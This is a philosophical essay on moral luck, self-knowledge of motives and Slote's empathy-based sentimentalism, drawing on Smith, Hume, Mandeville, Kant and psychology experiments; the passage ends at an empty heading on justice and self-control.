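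Some critics suspected that people had misunderstood the question, but Cushman later reported results that count against this. Smith had noticed a similar pattern in gratitude. We feel less obliged to a man who did his best for us if he contributed only a little and the benefit came mainly from other people's efforts.

Cushman told his volunteers exactly what Jenny wanted and believed, so they did not have to infer her intentions, which is the hardest part of the spectator's task. In *Mental states*, a review of the research, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that the results of an action probably influence us even more in daily life, where the signs of a person's intentions are often subtle and take more effort to interpret. People who are doing another mental task at the same time judge accidental harm more harshly, although they can still tell that it was an accident.

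### Lucky and unlucky people side by side

If our feelings conflict with a rule we accept, we should be able to notice it by comparing a lucky person with an unlucky one. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, asked people to compare two mothers, Anna and Beth. Each runs a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the telephone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

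When 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, they judged Anna more harshly than Beth. Kneer and Machery measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap was 0.44 for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Another 95 people read about and rated both mothers. Of these, 89 per cent rated the two actions equally wrong and 87 per cent rated the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 64 per cent gave them the same punishment.

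Kneer and Machery got much the same results with a story about a toymaker who uses untested paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten further experiments with 2,043 people in all. In one of the stories, a strawberry farmer spends her budget on new kitchens for her workers instead of on flood protection. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills a worker and his two children. When people read only one ending, the gap between the endings was 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment. When they compared two farmers who differed only in their luck, it fell to 0.49 and 0.63. The next table shows how many people gave the lucky and the unlucky person the same rating when they saw both.

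| Story | People | Same blame | Same punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | 95 | 87% | 64% |
| Toymaker | 320 | 83% | 55% |
| Flood | 84 | more than 60% | 49% |

Kneer and Machery go too far when they conclude that there is no puzzle of moral luck, because most people do not think that luck affects how much blame someone deserves. Smith would have expected their result, since he thought that people accept the rule about intentions whenever they consider it directly, and it is hard not to consider it when comparing two stories that differ only in their endings. A person who gives Anna and Beth the same rating may still feel angrier with Anna, since, as Hume noticed, correcting a verdict can leave the feeling unchanged. A large minority, sometimes about half, still punish the unlucky person more after seeing both stories, so at least their judgements need explaining.

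The experiments have improved on Smith's account of why results affect us. He mostly says that pain arouses resentment directly. Kneer and Machery had 566 people each read about one mother, then asked them what she knew and how likely an accident had been. People thought Anna and Beth knew equally little. But they put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average if the boy had drowned and 47 per cent if he had not, and they were more inclined to say Anna should have seen the danger. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was because we know it happened. It accounted for much of the extra blame. Smith had described the same bias in the case of the frightened horse, but did not treat it as a general explanation.

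Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, think that negligence also explains some of Cushman's findings. Cushman did not tell people whether Jenny had taken precautions. When she burned her partner by accident, they may have assumed that she had been careless and blamed her for negligence rather than for the result. Nobes and his colleagues also suggest that it may be reasonable to revise our opinion in this way. Careless people cause more accidents than careful ones, so an accident is some evidence of carelessness. This is a good defence of a spectator who does not know what precautions somebody took, since she is treating the result as a sign of a state of mind that she cannot see, much as Hume treats actions. It does not defend someone who knows that two people took the same precautions and still thinks the unlucky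 one more careless.

Hindsight bias matters in court, where judges and juries usually learn what harm resulted before they consider whether the defendant was careless. Kneer and Skoczeń tested several remedies. Asking people to estimate the risk before they heard the outcome did little to reduce the bias. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best.

Kneer and Skoczeń found that people's views about risk and negligence in the flood story explained almost all of the effect on blame, but only about a third of the effect on punishment. Nobes and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with 241 people about a householder who confronts a suspected burglar. People usually gave the householder a heavy punishment only when they thought he had been negligent and somebody had also come to harm. This is close to Smith's compound, which requires both a fault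 in the agent and a sufferer whose resentment we can share.

The word "blame" causes some confusion because it can mean either a judgement that an act was wrong or a demand for punishment. The first is mainly a judgement of the agent's mind, while the second is also a response to what the victim has suffered. Cushman asked how much blame a person deserved, and the answers resembled those about punishment. Kneer and Machery instead asked how blameworthy the person was and got answers that resembled those about wrongness.

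Praise seems to depend less than blame on whether the agent controlled the result. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's lack of control greatly reduced people's blame for a harm but did not similarly reduce their praise for a benefit. They suggest that people take more trouble over blame because it harms its target and may lead to retaliation, while mistaken praise does little harm. Smith observed something similar about messengers. Nobody minded when kings rewarded an officer who brought news of a victory, but it seemed barbarous when Tigranes of Armenia beheaded the man who brought him news of an approaching enemy. Smith thought that we go along with a kind feeling for almost any reason, but need a very solid one to go along with a hostile feeling. Motives still affect praise. In the research Kupfer and colleagues review, people thought an act more praiseworthy when the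 agent wanted to help than when he was serving himself, so they would probably rank the former patient above the caterer.

Smith's belief that the irregularity is universal is less certain. Most of the volunteers in these experiments were Westerners. Nobes and colleagues discuss earlier research in which Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm. The earlier researchers thought the Yasawans cared more about results than intentions. Nobes and colleagues reply that the Yasawans may instead be stricter about carelessness. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to ask the Yasawans how careless they thought the agents were.

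### Keeping the heart out of court

Smith thinks it is fortunate that our feelings break the rule that people should be judged by their intentions alone. If people resented a malicious wish as fiercely as a malicious act, he argues, they would want to punish anyone they suspected of such a wish, and every court "would become a real inquisition". Instead, people punish only actions that do harm or attempt it, and leave intentions and feelings to God, "the great Judge of hearts".

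He combines two distinct reasons. One is that we cannot prove what is in another person's heart. If a court could fine the caterer for giving out of greed, the nurse might have to testify to his motive with only his bid for the contract and her own imagination to go on. Good behaviour would not protect anyone, because a person can behave well and still have a bad wish. This is a strong argument against punishing motives on suspicion, but it weakens as the evidence improves, and it has little force if the caterer has written down his real reasons in a diary. It also does not show that courts should ignore states of mind, which they have to consider when they distinguish murder from an accident.

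The other reason is safety, and it would still apply if a court could read every mind correctly. People can usually control what they do, but have much less control over what they wish. If wishes were punished, a man who wished his rival dead and then went home would be as liable to punishment as a murderer, and nobody could be sure of staying within the law. People can decide to obey a rule against harmful actions, and someone with a bad plan can still change his mind without penalty. Smith says that to punish people for the affections of the heart alone, when they have committed no crime, is "the most insolent and barbarous tyranny", and he makes no exception for affections that we can prove.

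The safety argument is the better of the two, but it justifies less than Smith needs. It shows that courts should wait for an action before they punish, but not that they should punish a man who shoots and hits more severely than one who shoots and misses, because both have acted and both could have obeyed the law by not shooting. Smith counts attempts among the proper objects of punishment and thinks every country should make attempted murder a capital crime, so on this point he would rather correct the irregularity than defend it.

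Smith separately defends our habit of giving good intentions less than full credit. If we gave them full credit, he argues, people might be content with wishing the world well. So we are right to ask a man who has only noble sentiments, "What have you done?" We may love and esteem him, but we owe him nothing. That answer is fair to someone who never tried, but harder on someone who tried and had bad luck, or who never had the chance, like Hume's good man in the dungeon. Smith accepts that such a person may deserve a reward, but says he cannot demand it.

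Smith thinks that we take more care of other people because we dread causing their suffering, even innocently. This argument is plausible when more care would have helped, but it gives no reason to make anyone suffer for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented.

Smith presents all this as evidence of God's wisdom, which he says we can admire even in human weakness and folly. An atheist can fully accept the argument from safety, because it depends only on what people can control and what they have reason to fear. But without providence, we lose the assurance that the irregularity is useful as a whole. Each part then needs its own justification, and nobody has yet given a good one for treating a missed shot as a lesser crime. Smith could also tell the victims of hidden malice that God would eventually judge the motives that human courts ignore. Without that promise, some malicious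 people will go unpunished, though this is probably still better than letting courts hunt for bad motives.

Kupfer and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation in place of the religious one. They propose that people consider an agent's state of mind when the benefits, such as knowing whom to trust in future, outweigh drawbacks such as mental effort and the risk of a quarrel. This fits the finding that busy or distracted people rely more on results. But the explanation is rather easy to fit to other findings too, unless someone measures the benefits and drawbacks independently. Even if it is true, it explains why we have these feelings without showing that we should act on them.

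In Smith's account, luck affects even a man's judgement of himself, though he needs no proof of his own motives. Someone who resolved on a crime but was prevented by an accident from committing it knows that his heart is as guilty as if he had gone through with it. Yet he thanks Heaven for his escape, and his good luck reduces or removes his sense of guilt.

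## The impartial spectator and the motives we hide from ourselves

Smith thinks that people judge themselves in much the same way as they judge others, and that they often do it badly. A donor may therefore misjudge his own motives, even though he seems better placed to know them than the nurse, who has to infer or imagine them. Smith explains why in Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which contains some of his main changes for the sixth edition (1790).

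### Learning to look at oneself

Smith imagines a man who has grown up alone. This man would feel joy and sorrow, but he would attend only to what caused them. He would take no further pleasure in the fact that he felt joy. He could no more ask whether his feelings were proper than whether his face was beautiful, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people are the mirror for feelings, since their faces and behaviour show when they share what he feels and when they disapprove.

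Shaftesbury had already described feelings about feelings, which he called reflected affections. Smith adds that nobody would have them without company. That claim may be too strong, since a castaway who eats all his food on the first day will soon think badly of his greed. But he would regret the greed as imprudent, and it is less clear that he would feel he deserved anyone's contempt.

According to Smith, we begin by judging other people and then find that they judge us just as freely. We become anxious to know whether we deserve their judgement, so we try to see our own conduct as they see it. To do this, Smith says, he divides himself into two persons, a spectator who judges and an agent who is judged. He approves of what he did if, as the spectator, he can enter into the motives he had as the agent. The caterer who wonders whether his gift was generous has to imagine how it would look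 to somebody who was not bidding for the contract.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

Real spectators often have a stake in what we do and seldom know the whole story. Smith says that a man who praises us for motives that had no influence on our conduct "applauds not us, but another person". He compares this to complimenting a woman on her complexion when she is wearing make-up. The compliment ought to remind her what people would think of her real skin. Similarly, if the nurse thanks the caterer for caring about the patients, her thanks should remind him that he was thinking about the managers.

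Smith therefore distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy, which is the desire to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. People who wanted only praise would be content to seem good and hide their vices. A person who wants to be praiseworthy cannot be satisfied with the nurse's thanks until he knows that she would still thank him if she knew his motive. He needs a judge who is both impartial and well informed, and no outsider knows enough, so he imagines such a judge. Smith calls the outsiders "the man without" and the imagined judge "the man within", and says that we can appeal from the first to the second as we would to a higher court.

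Smith argues that the desire to be praiseworthy has a different origin from the desire for praise. We want to resemble the people we admire, which requires having their admirable qualities, not just receiving applause. Praise then pleases us partly, but not only, as evidence that we have succeeded. People sometimes use unfair means to win praise, which they wouldn't do if they wanted it only as evidence. Similarly, a litigant who wanted only to find out whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges.

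The less sure we are of our own merit, the more we depend on what others think. Smith observes that mathematicians, who can prove their results, are often indifferent to the public, whereas poets suffer from bad reviews. Racine gave up writing for the stage after the poor reception of *Phaedra*. People judging their own characters seem to be more like the poets. Smith says that an innocent man accused of a crime knows perfectly what he has done, but hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of doing. The accusation therefore still troubles him.

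This is one reason why undeserved blame hurts sensible people more than undeserved praise pleases them. Another is that everyone believes a man who disclaims praise he has not earned, but they may not believe him when he denies a crime. Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse had broken on the wheel for murdering his son. With his last breath, Calas seemed to protest more against the disgrace than against the cruelty.

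When everybody condemns us, Smith says, the man within gives his opinion in our favour only "with fear and hesitation". He thinks an innocent person in this position can find real comfort only in God's judgement. If so, the imagined judge depends on real ones more than the comparison with a higher court suggests.

The imagined judge may also lack evidence. Smith admits that a man who does something praiseworthy may want both to deserve praise and to receive it, and that how far each desire influenced him "may frequently be unknown even to himself". Other people then decide according to their habits of thought or whether they like him. The caterer knows about his bid and remembers what he was thinking when he wrote the cheque, so he has much more evidence than the nurse. But to work out how much of the gift came from self-interest, he would have to know what he would have given if there had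 been no contract. The nurse would need to know this to apply Hutcheson's formula, and the caterer may be unable to tell her.

### Whose standpoint it is

The impartial spectator can be understood as the attitudes of the people around us, which we have learned to apply to ourselves. This reading fits Smith's image of society as a mirror. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, thinks it describes an early stage in the spectator's development, when we have a rudimentary inner spectator who represents the average view of the people we have met and helps us behave in ways they can sympathise with.

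AdamSmithWorks interprets the finished spectator as a modest ideal observer. Ideal observer theories hold that an act is right if an observer with certain perfect qualities would approve of it. Smith's version is modest because his observer needs only to be well informed and unbiased, and because ordinary people can construct him from their own experience. They become a little more impartial each time they adopt other people's cooler view of their conduct.

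Ben-Moshe also uses Smith's theory to reach a conclusion about reasons for action similar to that of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard argued that if I value my own humanity I must also value yours, because reasons are inherently public and have force for everybody. Critics replied that she had shown only that reasons need not be private. Ben-Moshe argues that from the impartial spectator's standpoint, I see that my perspective is one among many and no better than the others. That shared standpoint determines how much weight at least some of my reasons have, and these shared weights limit what I may do for private reasons. The caterer and his rival both want the contract, and from the shared standpoint the caterer's wish does not count for more because it is his, so he may compete for the contract but may not cheat to get it. Ben-Moshe accepts that the argument applies only to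 people who can sympathise with others and want others to sympathise with them.

Smith's most famous example supports the more demanding interpretations. He imagines an earthquake that swallows up China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the uncertainty of life, and sleep soundly, but he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to overcome such strong self-love, and that the man is restrained instead by the thought that he matters no more than anyone else. His neighbours may have taught him not to kill, but this thought gives equal weight to people they hardly ever consider.

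### Local prejudice

If we construct the impartial spectator from our neighbours' reactions, he may share their prejudices. Suppose everyone in the hospital's town despises foreigners, and a donor stipulates that none of his money may be spent on foreign patients. When the donor asks what an impartial spectator would think, he may imagine a sensible local man who approves.

Smith answers that people who want to deserve approval realise that the spectators around them are ignorant or biased. They then imagine a spectator who is neither, and can use his standard to criticise their neighbours. Ben-Moshe suggests how a whole society might do this in stages. The townspeople would learn more about the foreigners and imagine being in their situation. They would begin to take the foreigners' interests into account, which would make it easier to imagine being one of them. Eventually they would see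 those interests as equal to their own.

This answer works well when a prejudice rests on false beliefs or self-interest. It works less well if the donor knows a good deal about foreigners, gains nothing by excluding them, and still feels the contempt he learned as a child. Smith could rightly say that a man who despises one side is not impartial, but the donor has to recognise his contempt as a bias before he can correct for it, and he may think any decent person would feel it. Somebody also has to start the stages, and people seldom bother to imagine the lives of those they despise.

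Perhaps we could test the spectator's standard itself. AdamSmithWorks reports Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's dilemma for this proposal. If we ask whether the impartial spectator would approve of his own reactions, he is bound to approve, because they will agree with his own. If we ask a different spectator, we have to explain why the new one is not the real standard. AdamSmithWorks concludes that the spectator probably needs no further test. That seems the best reading of Smith, but it means that the donor cannot be certain he has outgrown his town. He can only keep learning about the people he excludes and see whether his feelings change.

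### Self-deceit

Even people with a sound idea of the impartial spectator often fail to consult him honestly. Smith says that we examine our conduct both before and after we act, and that we are most biased beforehand, when an honest view would do the most good. A strong passion makes it hard to keep another person's point of view in mind. We get only "instantaneous glimpses" of how our plan would look to that person, and even these are not quite accurate.

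Once the passion has gone, we can judge more coolly, but by then it is too late to do more than repent. We may not even repent, because thinking badly of ourselves is unpleasant and we avoid looking at the evidence. Smith compares the man who examines his own faults without flinching to a surgeon whose hand is steady when he operates on himself. Some people go further and deliberately stir up an old hatred so that they need not admit it was unjust. If the caterer had spread a false rumour about his rival, he might spend the next month recalling everything his rival had ever done to annoy him.

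Smith uses self-deceit as an argument against Hutcheson. If we judged by a special moral sense, he says, we should judge our own passions more accurately than other people's, because they are closer to us. The argument is clever but not decisive, because the moral sense, as Hutcheson describes it, responds to what we believe the motive is. Self-love could distort a person's opinion of his own motive, and his moral sense would then approve of a generosity he did not have.

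Smith's remedy is a set of general rules. We notice that certain actions shock us, hear everyone around us condemn them, and resolve never to do anything of the kind. The rules come from these reactions, so someone who sees a man murder a trusting friend doesn't need a rule to be horrified. The rule becomes useful later, when the witness is in a rage himself. He may then think his enemy's death would be a small return for a slight insult, and if he had never considered such a case before, he might believe that every impartial spectator agreed with him. He hesitates because he made the rule in a calmer mood, while thinking about other people.

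This is sensible advice about conduct, and it works partly because the man does not have to understand his own motives, only to know that he is about to kill someone. For the same reason, he cannot learn his motives from the rule. The caterer could follow a rule of giving a tenth of his profits to charity without learning why he gives. To apply a rule against giving for the sake of gain, he would need the self-knowledge he lacks.

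General rules can also preserve a local prejudice, since they depend on what shocks the people around us. AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* (2021) argues that Smith's distinction between conscience and rules lets him avoid the usual choice between universal and relative moral standards. But conscience can correct the rules only if it no longer depends on the opinions that produced them.

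### Mandeville on disguised pride

Smith treats self-deceit as a weakness that good people can resist. Mandeville thought that even the people who seem most virtuous are gratifying their pride. He argued this in an essay on the origin of moral virtue, which he published in 1714 as part of *The Fable of the Bees*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*.

In *The Fable of the Bees*, Mandeville begins with rulers who want people to restrain their appetites for the good of others. They cannot afford to pay everyone for this, so they invent a reward out of praise, which costs nothing. They tell people that human beings are far nobler than animals, and divide mankind into low creatures who chase pleasure and high-spirited ones who conquer themselves. The proudest people then endure great hardship to belong to the better class, and the rest pretend that they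 belong. Mandeville concludes that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride". He says parents use the same method when they praise a small girl's clumsy curtsy as perfect.

He agrees with Hutcheson that we cannot judge an action without knowing its motive, but his standard for a good motive is much stricter. A virtuous person must act against natural impulse, from a rational ambition to be good. Pity is a natural impulse, so acting from pity is not virtuous. Someone who snatches a baby from the edge of a fire deserves no credit, because he acted to spare himself the pain of watching the baby fall. By this standard, the former patient's concern for the ward has no merit even if it is sincere.

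One objection is that some people do good in secret and so cannot be seeking applause. Mandeville replies that they still enjoy contemplating their own worth, and that this pleasure is as sure a sign of pride as trembling is of fear. But a pleasure that follows an act need not have been its motive. The former patient may be pleased that the ward has new beds because he wanted the patients to sleep better. If he had cared only about himself, he would have had less reason to be pleased. Likewise, the man who saves the baby would not have suffered at seeing it burn if he had not cared what happened to it.

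Smith answers Mandeville near the end of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by distinguishing three desires. The love of virtue is the desire to deserve approval. The love of true glory is the desire to receive approval we deserve. Vanity is the desire for approval we do not deserve, for more of it than we deserve, or for noisy displays of it. All three refer in some way to what other people feel or ought to feel, and Smith thinks Mandeville exploits this resemblance to call them all vanity. Mandeville's general mistake, according to Smith, is to treat a passion as wholly vicious if it can be vicious in any degree.

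A man who loves virtue does not much mind when people despise him by mistake, because he knows that he deserves better. That knowledge would not comfort a vain man. Smith compares the lover of virtue to a friend who comes to a masquerade dressed as our enemy and is amused when we insult him, because he knows that the insults are meant for someone else.

Smith is right that wanting to be good differs from wanting to seem good, and that only the second is vanity, but this distinction does not tell us how common each desire is. He declines to discuss whether even the most public-spirited acts come from self-love, on the grounds that self-love can be a virtuous motive. He also gives Mandeville grounds for an objection in the passage about China, where he says that we sacrifice our interests to other people's out of a love of the grandeur and dignity "of our own characters". Mandeville would call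 that pride. Smith can reply that someone who makes such a sacrifice wants his character to be good and not merely to enjoy thinking so, though the person himself may find it hard to tell which he wants.

### Kant's dear self

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted that we can never wholly remove suspicion of this kind. He held that an act that conforms to duty has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines someone who examines himself as carefully as possible and finds no motive except duty strong enough to explain a great sacrifice. This person still cannot safely conclude that duty moved him, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. Kant says that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, and that when we look closely at people's thoughts and efforts, we everywhere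 meet "the dear self".

Kant's claim is more careful than Mandeville's. He says only that we can never rule out self-love, not that it is always at work, and he thinks morality would survive even if it were. Reason commands what ought to happen, whether or not anybody has ever done it from the right motive. We would owe our friends complete honesty even if no friend had ever been honest. Kant warns that deriving the idea of duty from examples of human conduct gives an easy victory to those who ridicule morality.

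Smith derives moral rules from experience, so he cannot make this reply, but he needs it less because he allows people some credit for mixed motives. If the former patient gave mostly out of concern and a little for the pleasure of seeing his name on the board, an impartial spectator can sympathise with both motives. For Kant, it matters a great deal whether self-love was his real motive. Uncertainty about our motives therefore undermines Kant's verdicts on particular people more than it undermines Smith's, though it does not affect Kant's idea of duty.

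### Experiments on knowing one's own reasons

Mandeville, Smith and Kant relied on their own observation of people. Psychologists have since tested whether we know why we do things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. In their best-known study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

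Nisbett and Wilson argue that people do not observe the causes of their choices, so they ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that. In a related experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to judge a job applicant and varied what they were told about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled a cup of coffee. Except when judging her intelligence, people were poor at saying which facts had influenced them. Their answers closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had not judged her. If this is how people usually explain themselves, the former patient who says he gave out of concern for the ward may be drawing the same conclusion as the nurse from the same facts.

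In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features of the wrong face, such as its earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

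Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later tried a similar trick with moral opinions. In a study reported in 2012, they asked 160 people to rate statements in a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the changes. Those who missed a change often argued sensibly for the opposite of what they had marked.

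In an early reply to Nisbett and Wilson, critics objected that the pair had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the experiment with the job applicant and found clear evidence that people did have some access to what had influenced them. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it, which seems a better question.

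*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to tell us. A shopper who says that she chose a pair because it felt smoother may be giving her reason correctly, even if it felt smoother only because it came last. She knows that she acted on her impression, although she does not know what caused it. Similarly, the former patient may have felt more generous than usual because it was a sunny morning. He could be unaware of this and still be right that he gave out of concern for the patients.

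This defence applies less easily to choice blindness, because there people explain a choice they never made. But they may have forgotten which face they chose, and most people care much less about a photograph than about a month in hospital. The moral questionnaire is more worrying, though a tick on a form may be a poor measure of what someone believes. Both experiments show that the fluency and sincerity of an explanation are weak evidence that it is true, but they don't establish that people never know their own motives.

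None of these experiments gave people much to gain by deceiving themselves. In 1999, Daniel Batson and colleagues came closer to Smith's subject by asking people to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win prizes and the other was dull. The researchers mentioned that most people think it fairest to toss a coin, and left one in the room. About 85 per cent of those who tossed it in private gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin should have given it to about half of them. When people sat facing a mirror, half of those who tossed the coin took the better task.

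The sample was small, but the result fits Smith's account well. People seem to have wanted to think of themselves as fair without giving anything up, and found this harder when they had to look at themselves. The mirror probably made them compare what they were doing with a rule they already accepted. It cannot have shown them anything new about their motives, but they could follow the rule without knowing why they had been tempted to break it.

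## Whether approval needs empathy with the agent: Slote and his critics

If people often misjudge their own motives, a spectator who has to infer or imagine those motives seems even more likely to get them wrong. In *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), the American philosopher Michael Slote proposes a more direct process, in which we approve of an agent by catching the feeling that moves her. He keeps Hume's idea that feelings pass from one person to another, but changes whose feelings the spectator has to share.

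### Warmth and chill

Slote developed the theory from Hume's passing remark that we feel warmed when we see one friend treat another warmly. He summarises it in *On Moral Sentimentalism* (2015), Roughley and Schramme's collection of essays on his book. An agent empathises with someone and acts from the concern this produces. An observer who empathises with the agent catches some of her warmth, and this second-hand warmth is moral approval. If the agent is cold-hearted, the observer feels a chill, which is disapproval.

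Slote thinks Hume's official theory makes it hard to see why we do not morally approve of inanimate objects. His own theory explains this easily, because a comfortable house pleases its owner but feels no warmth towards him that an observer could share. Pauer-Studer (2016), in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, points out that Slote's theory therefore restricts moral blame to human agents.

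Slote's main evidence is that our moral judgements tend to match the strength of our empathy. A child drowning in front of us moves us more than a distant child whom a gift to Oxfam would save, and we think it worse to ignore the nearer child. He argues that the best explanation for this match is that empathy is part of our moral concepts. But we would also find a match if empathy merely biased our judgements, so this evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

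Slote explains how moral words get their meaning by comparing "good" with "red". We pick out redness by the sensation it causes, although redness belongs to objects. Similarly, Slote says, moral goodness is whatever causes the warmth we feel towards agents through empathy. He thinks only the agent's own warmth could cause this feeling, so it follows from the meaning of "good" that good acts are warm and caring. On his view, an act is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of full empathic concern for others. Psychopaths, if they cannot catch other people's feelings, cannot fully understand moral words, just as people blind from birth cannot fully understand "red".

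### Two nurses and three theories

Suppose two nurses each stay an hour after their shifts with a patient frightened about an operation. One stays because she feels for her patient. The other wants to go home but is afraid that her patient's family will complain. Both speak gently and comfort their patients equally well. A visitor to another patient knows why each nurse stayed.

If she judges as Hume describes, she takes each nurse's behaviour as a sign of a lasting quality and shares the pleasure that this quality usually gives people. She approves of the kind nurse much more, because fear of complaints helps only patients whose relatives might complain, while kindness helps the others too. She may also think the other nurse prudent, a quality useful to that nurse herself.

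If the visitor judges as Smith describes, she imagines being each nurse. She finds that she too would feel for a frightened man, so she approves of the kind nurse's concern and shares the patient's gratitude. Her opinion of the other nurse depends on what the patient's family is like. If they have got one of the nurse's colleagues suspended for no good reason, the nurse's fear is proper, though the patient owes her only modest thanks. If they are easy-going, the visitor will think the nurse timid.

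On Slote's theory, the visitor approves of the kind nurse by catching her warmth. The visitor can catch no warmth from the other nurse's fear. The visitor may feel a chill if this nurse is indifferent to the patient's terror, but not if the nurse cares about him as much as most people would and is simply exhausted.

| Theory | Whose feelings matter | Kind nurse | Nurse who fears a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
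| Hume | Those of the people whom such a character affects | Strong approval | Weaker approval, with some esteem for prudence |
| Smith | The nurse's, compared with the visitor's own, and then the patient's | Approval of her concern, and a share in the patient's gratitude | Possible approval of her fear, but little gratitude |
| Slote | The nurse's | Approval, felt as warmth | No approval, and perhaps a chill |

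### Warmth that is not there

Suppose the visitor does not know why the nurses stayed. The frightened nurse smiles and holds her patient's hand, and the visitor warms to her. It is unclear whether this counts as approval on Slote's theory. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defines empathy so that if I feel sad because I think you are sad, but you are actually happy, I have not empathised with you. On that definition, the visitor has not approved of the frightened nurse, which is hard to believe of someone who sincerely praises her. If the warm feeling is enough for approval, the visitor does approve, but she is responding to her opinion of the nurse's motive, as an observer does with Hutcheson's moral sense.

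The comparison with "red" gives Slote part of an answer. Just as a white wall looks red under a red lamp, the frightened nurse's act may seem good without being so. But while someone who suspects the lamp can look at the wall in daylight, the visitor can check her impression only by finding out how the nurse behaves at other times. Hume relied on this kind of evidence.

Baier (2010), in *Is Empathy All We Need?*, argues that even if hard-heartedness were the only vice, we would still need a dependable way of telling how hard-hearted someone is. Helpful behaviour is not a dependable sign, because a person can feel another's pain and do nothing, or help because he knows of a need without sharing the distress.

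### Where the warmth comes from

Slote's account of the agent has a difficulty too. A nurse who empathises with the frightened patient should feel fear, which is not a warm feeling. If the warmth instead begins with the patient's relief or gratitude and passes through the nurse to the visitor, then, as Neil Roughley objects, we could not approve of helping someone who feels neither. We could not approve, for example, of a nurse sitting all evening with an unconscious man.

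Roughley and Schramme report that Roughley considers two answers Slote could give. Slote could treat the agent's warmth as a metaphor, but this would contradict his theory. Or he could say that the person who empathises feels what the other would feel in certain circumstances. He would then have to specify the circumstances, and if he chose those in which the feeling was appropriate, he would be relying on a standard of appropriateness that his theory does not supply. Slote replied that the agent's warmth draws on the warmth people experience in nurture. This helps with the case of the unconscious patient, but it makes the nurse's warmth look more like tenderness than like empathy with the patient.

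Roughley also asks why the motive we approve of has to come from empathy. A nurse might care about her patients without ever feeling what they feel. Slote answered that when we take on someone's emotion, we also take on what the emotion is about, and with it a motive to help. That may show that empathy leads to concern, but Roughley asked whether concern has to begin with empathy.

Disapproval is harder to explain, because a cold agent may have no feeling for the observer to catch. Roughley examines four possible accounts, including the suggestion that the observer fails to empathise with the agent's failure to empathise, and rejects them all. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, adds that we also fail to empathise with people whose tastes differ from ours, without blaming them. Roughley suggests that sentimentalists should instead explain at least one kind of disapproval as indignation, which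 is resentment we come to feel on the victim's behalf. Slote rejected Roughley's criticisms, but Roughley's suggestion is close to Smith's account of demerit and seems more promising than Slote's appeal to a chill.

### Liking and approving

Disapproval often feels hot. In *Smith contra Slote*, Frazer quotes the philosopher Angela Smith, who says that deliberate cruelty makes her seethe. Approval can be cool, as when we approve of someone who is careful to follow minor rules. Wrongdoers' feelings do not fit the scheme either. Baier points out that some killers act in a passion and enjoy it, and that pornography that shows such an act can warm a viewer.

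Slote can reply that only warmth caught from an agent's concern for others counts as approval. This reply deals with the pornography example, but not with Kauppinen's objection that feelings of warmth and cold need not be about anything. A person chilled by the north wind does not have a feeling about the wind. If thinking of a callous nurse merely chilled the visitor, she could think of something more pleasant and would have no reason to blame the nurse.

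Prinz thinks approval is closer to admiration. A kind nurse feels pity or anxiety and her patient feels gratitude, but a spectator who admires the nurse looks up to her, which neither the nurse nor the patient is doing. If the nurse were full of admiration for herself, we would admire her less.

Catching someone's warmth seems to explain why we like her better than it explains why we approve of her. Kauppinen describes a mother who feels so strongly for her daughter that she pushes other people's children aside to get her a college place. We may find her love touching and still disapprove. Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, similarly argues that we can empathise with an agent and judge her action wrong. In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), Slote says that a Mafia member who feels only for his own family has incomplete empathy, and he could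 say the same of the mother. This gives the right verdict, but an observer now has to notice that the mother lacks concern for the other children, and the observer could notice this while feeling nothing but the mother's love.

### Justice and self-control

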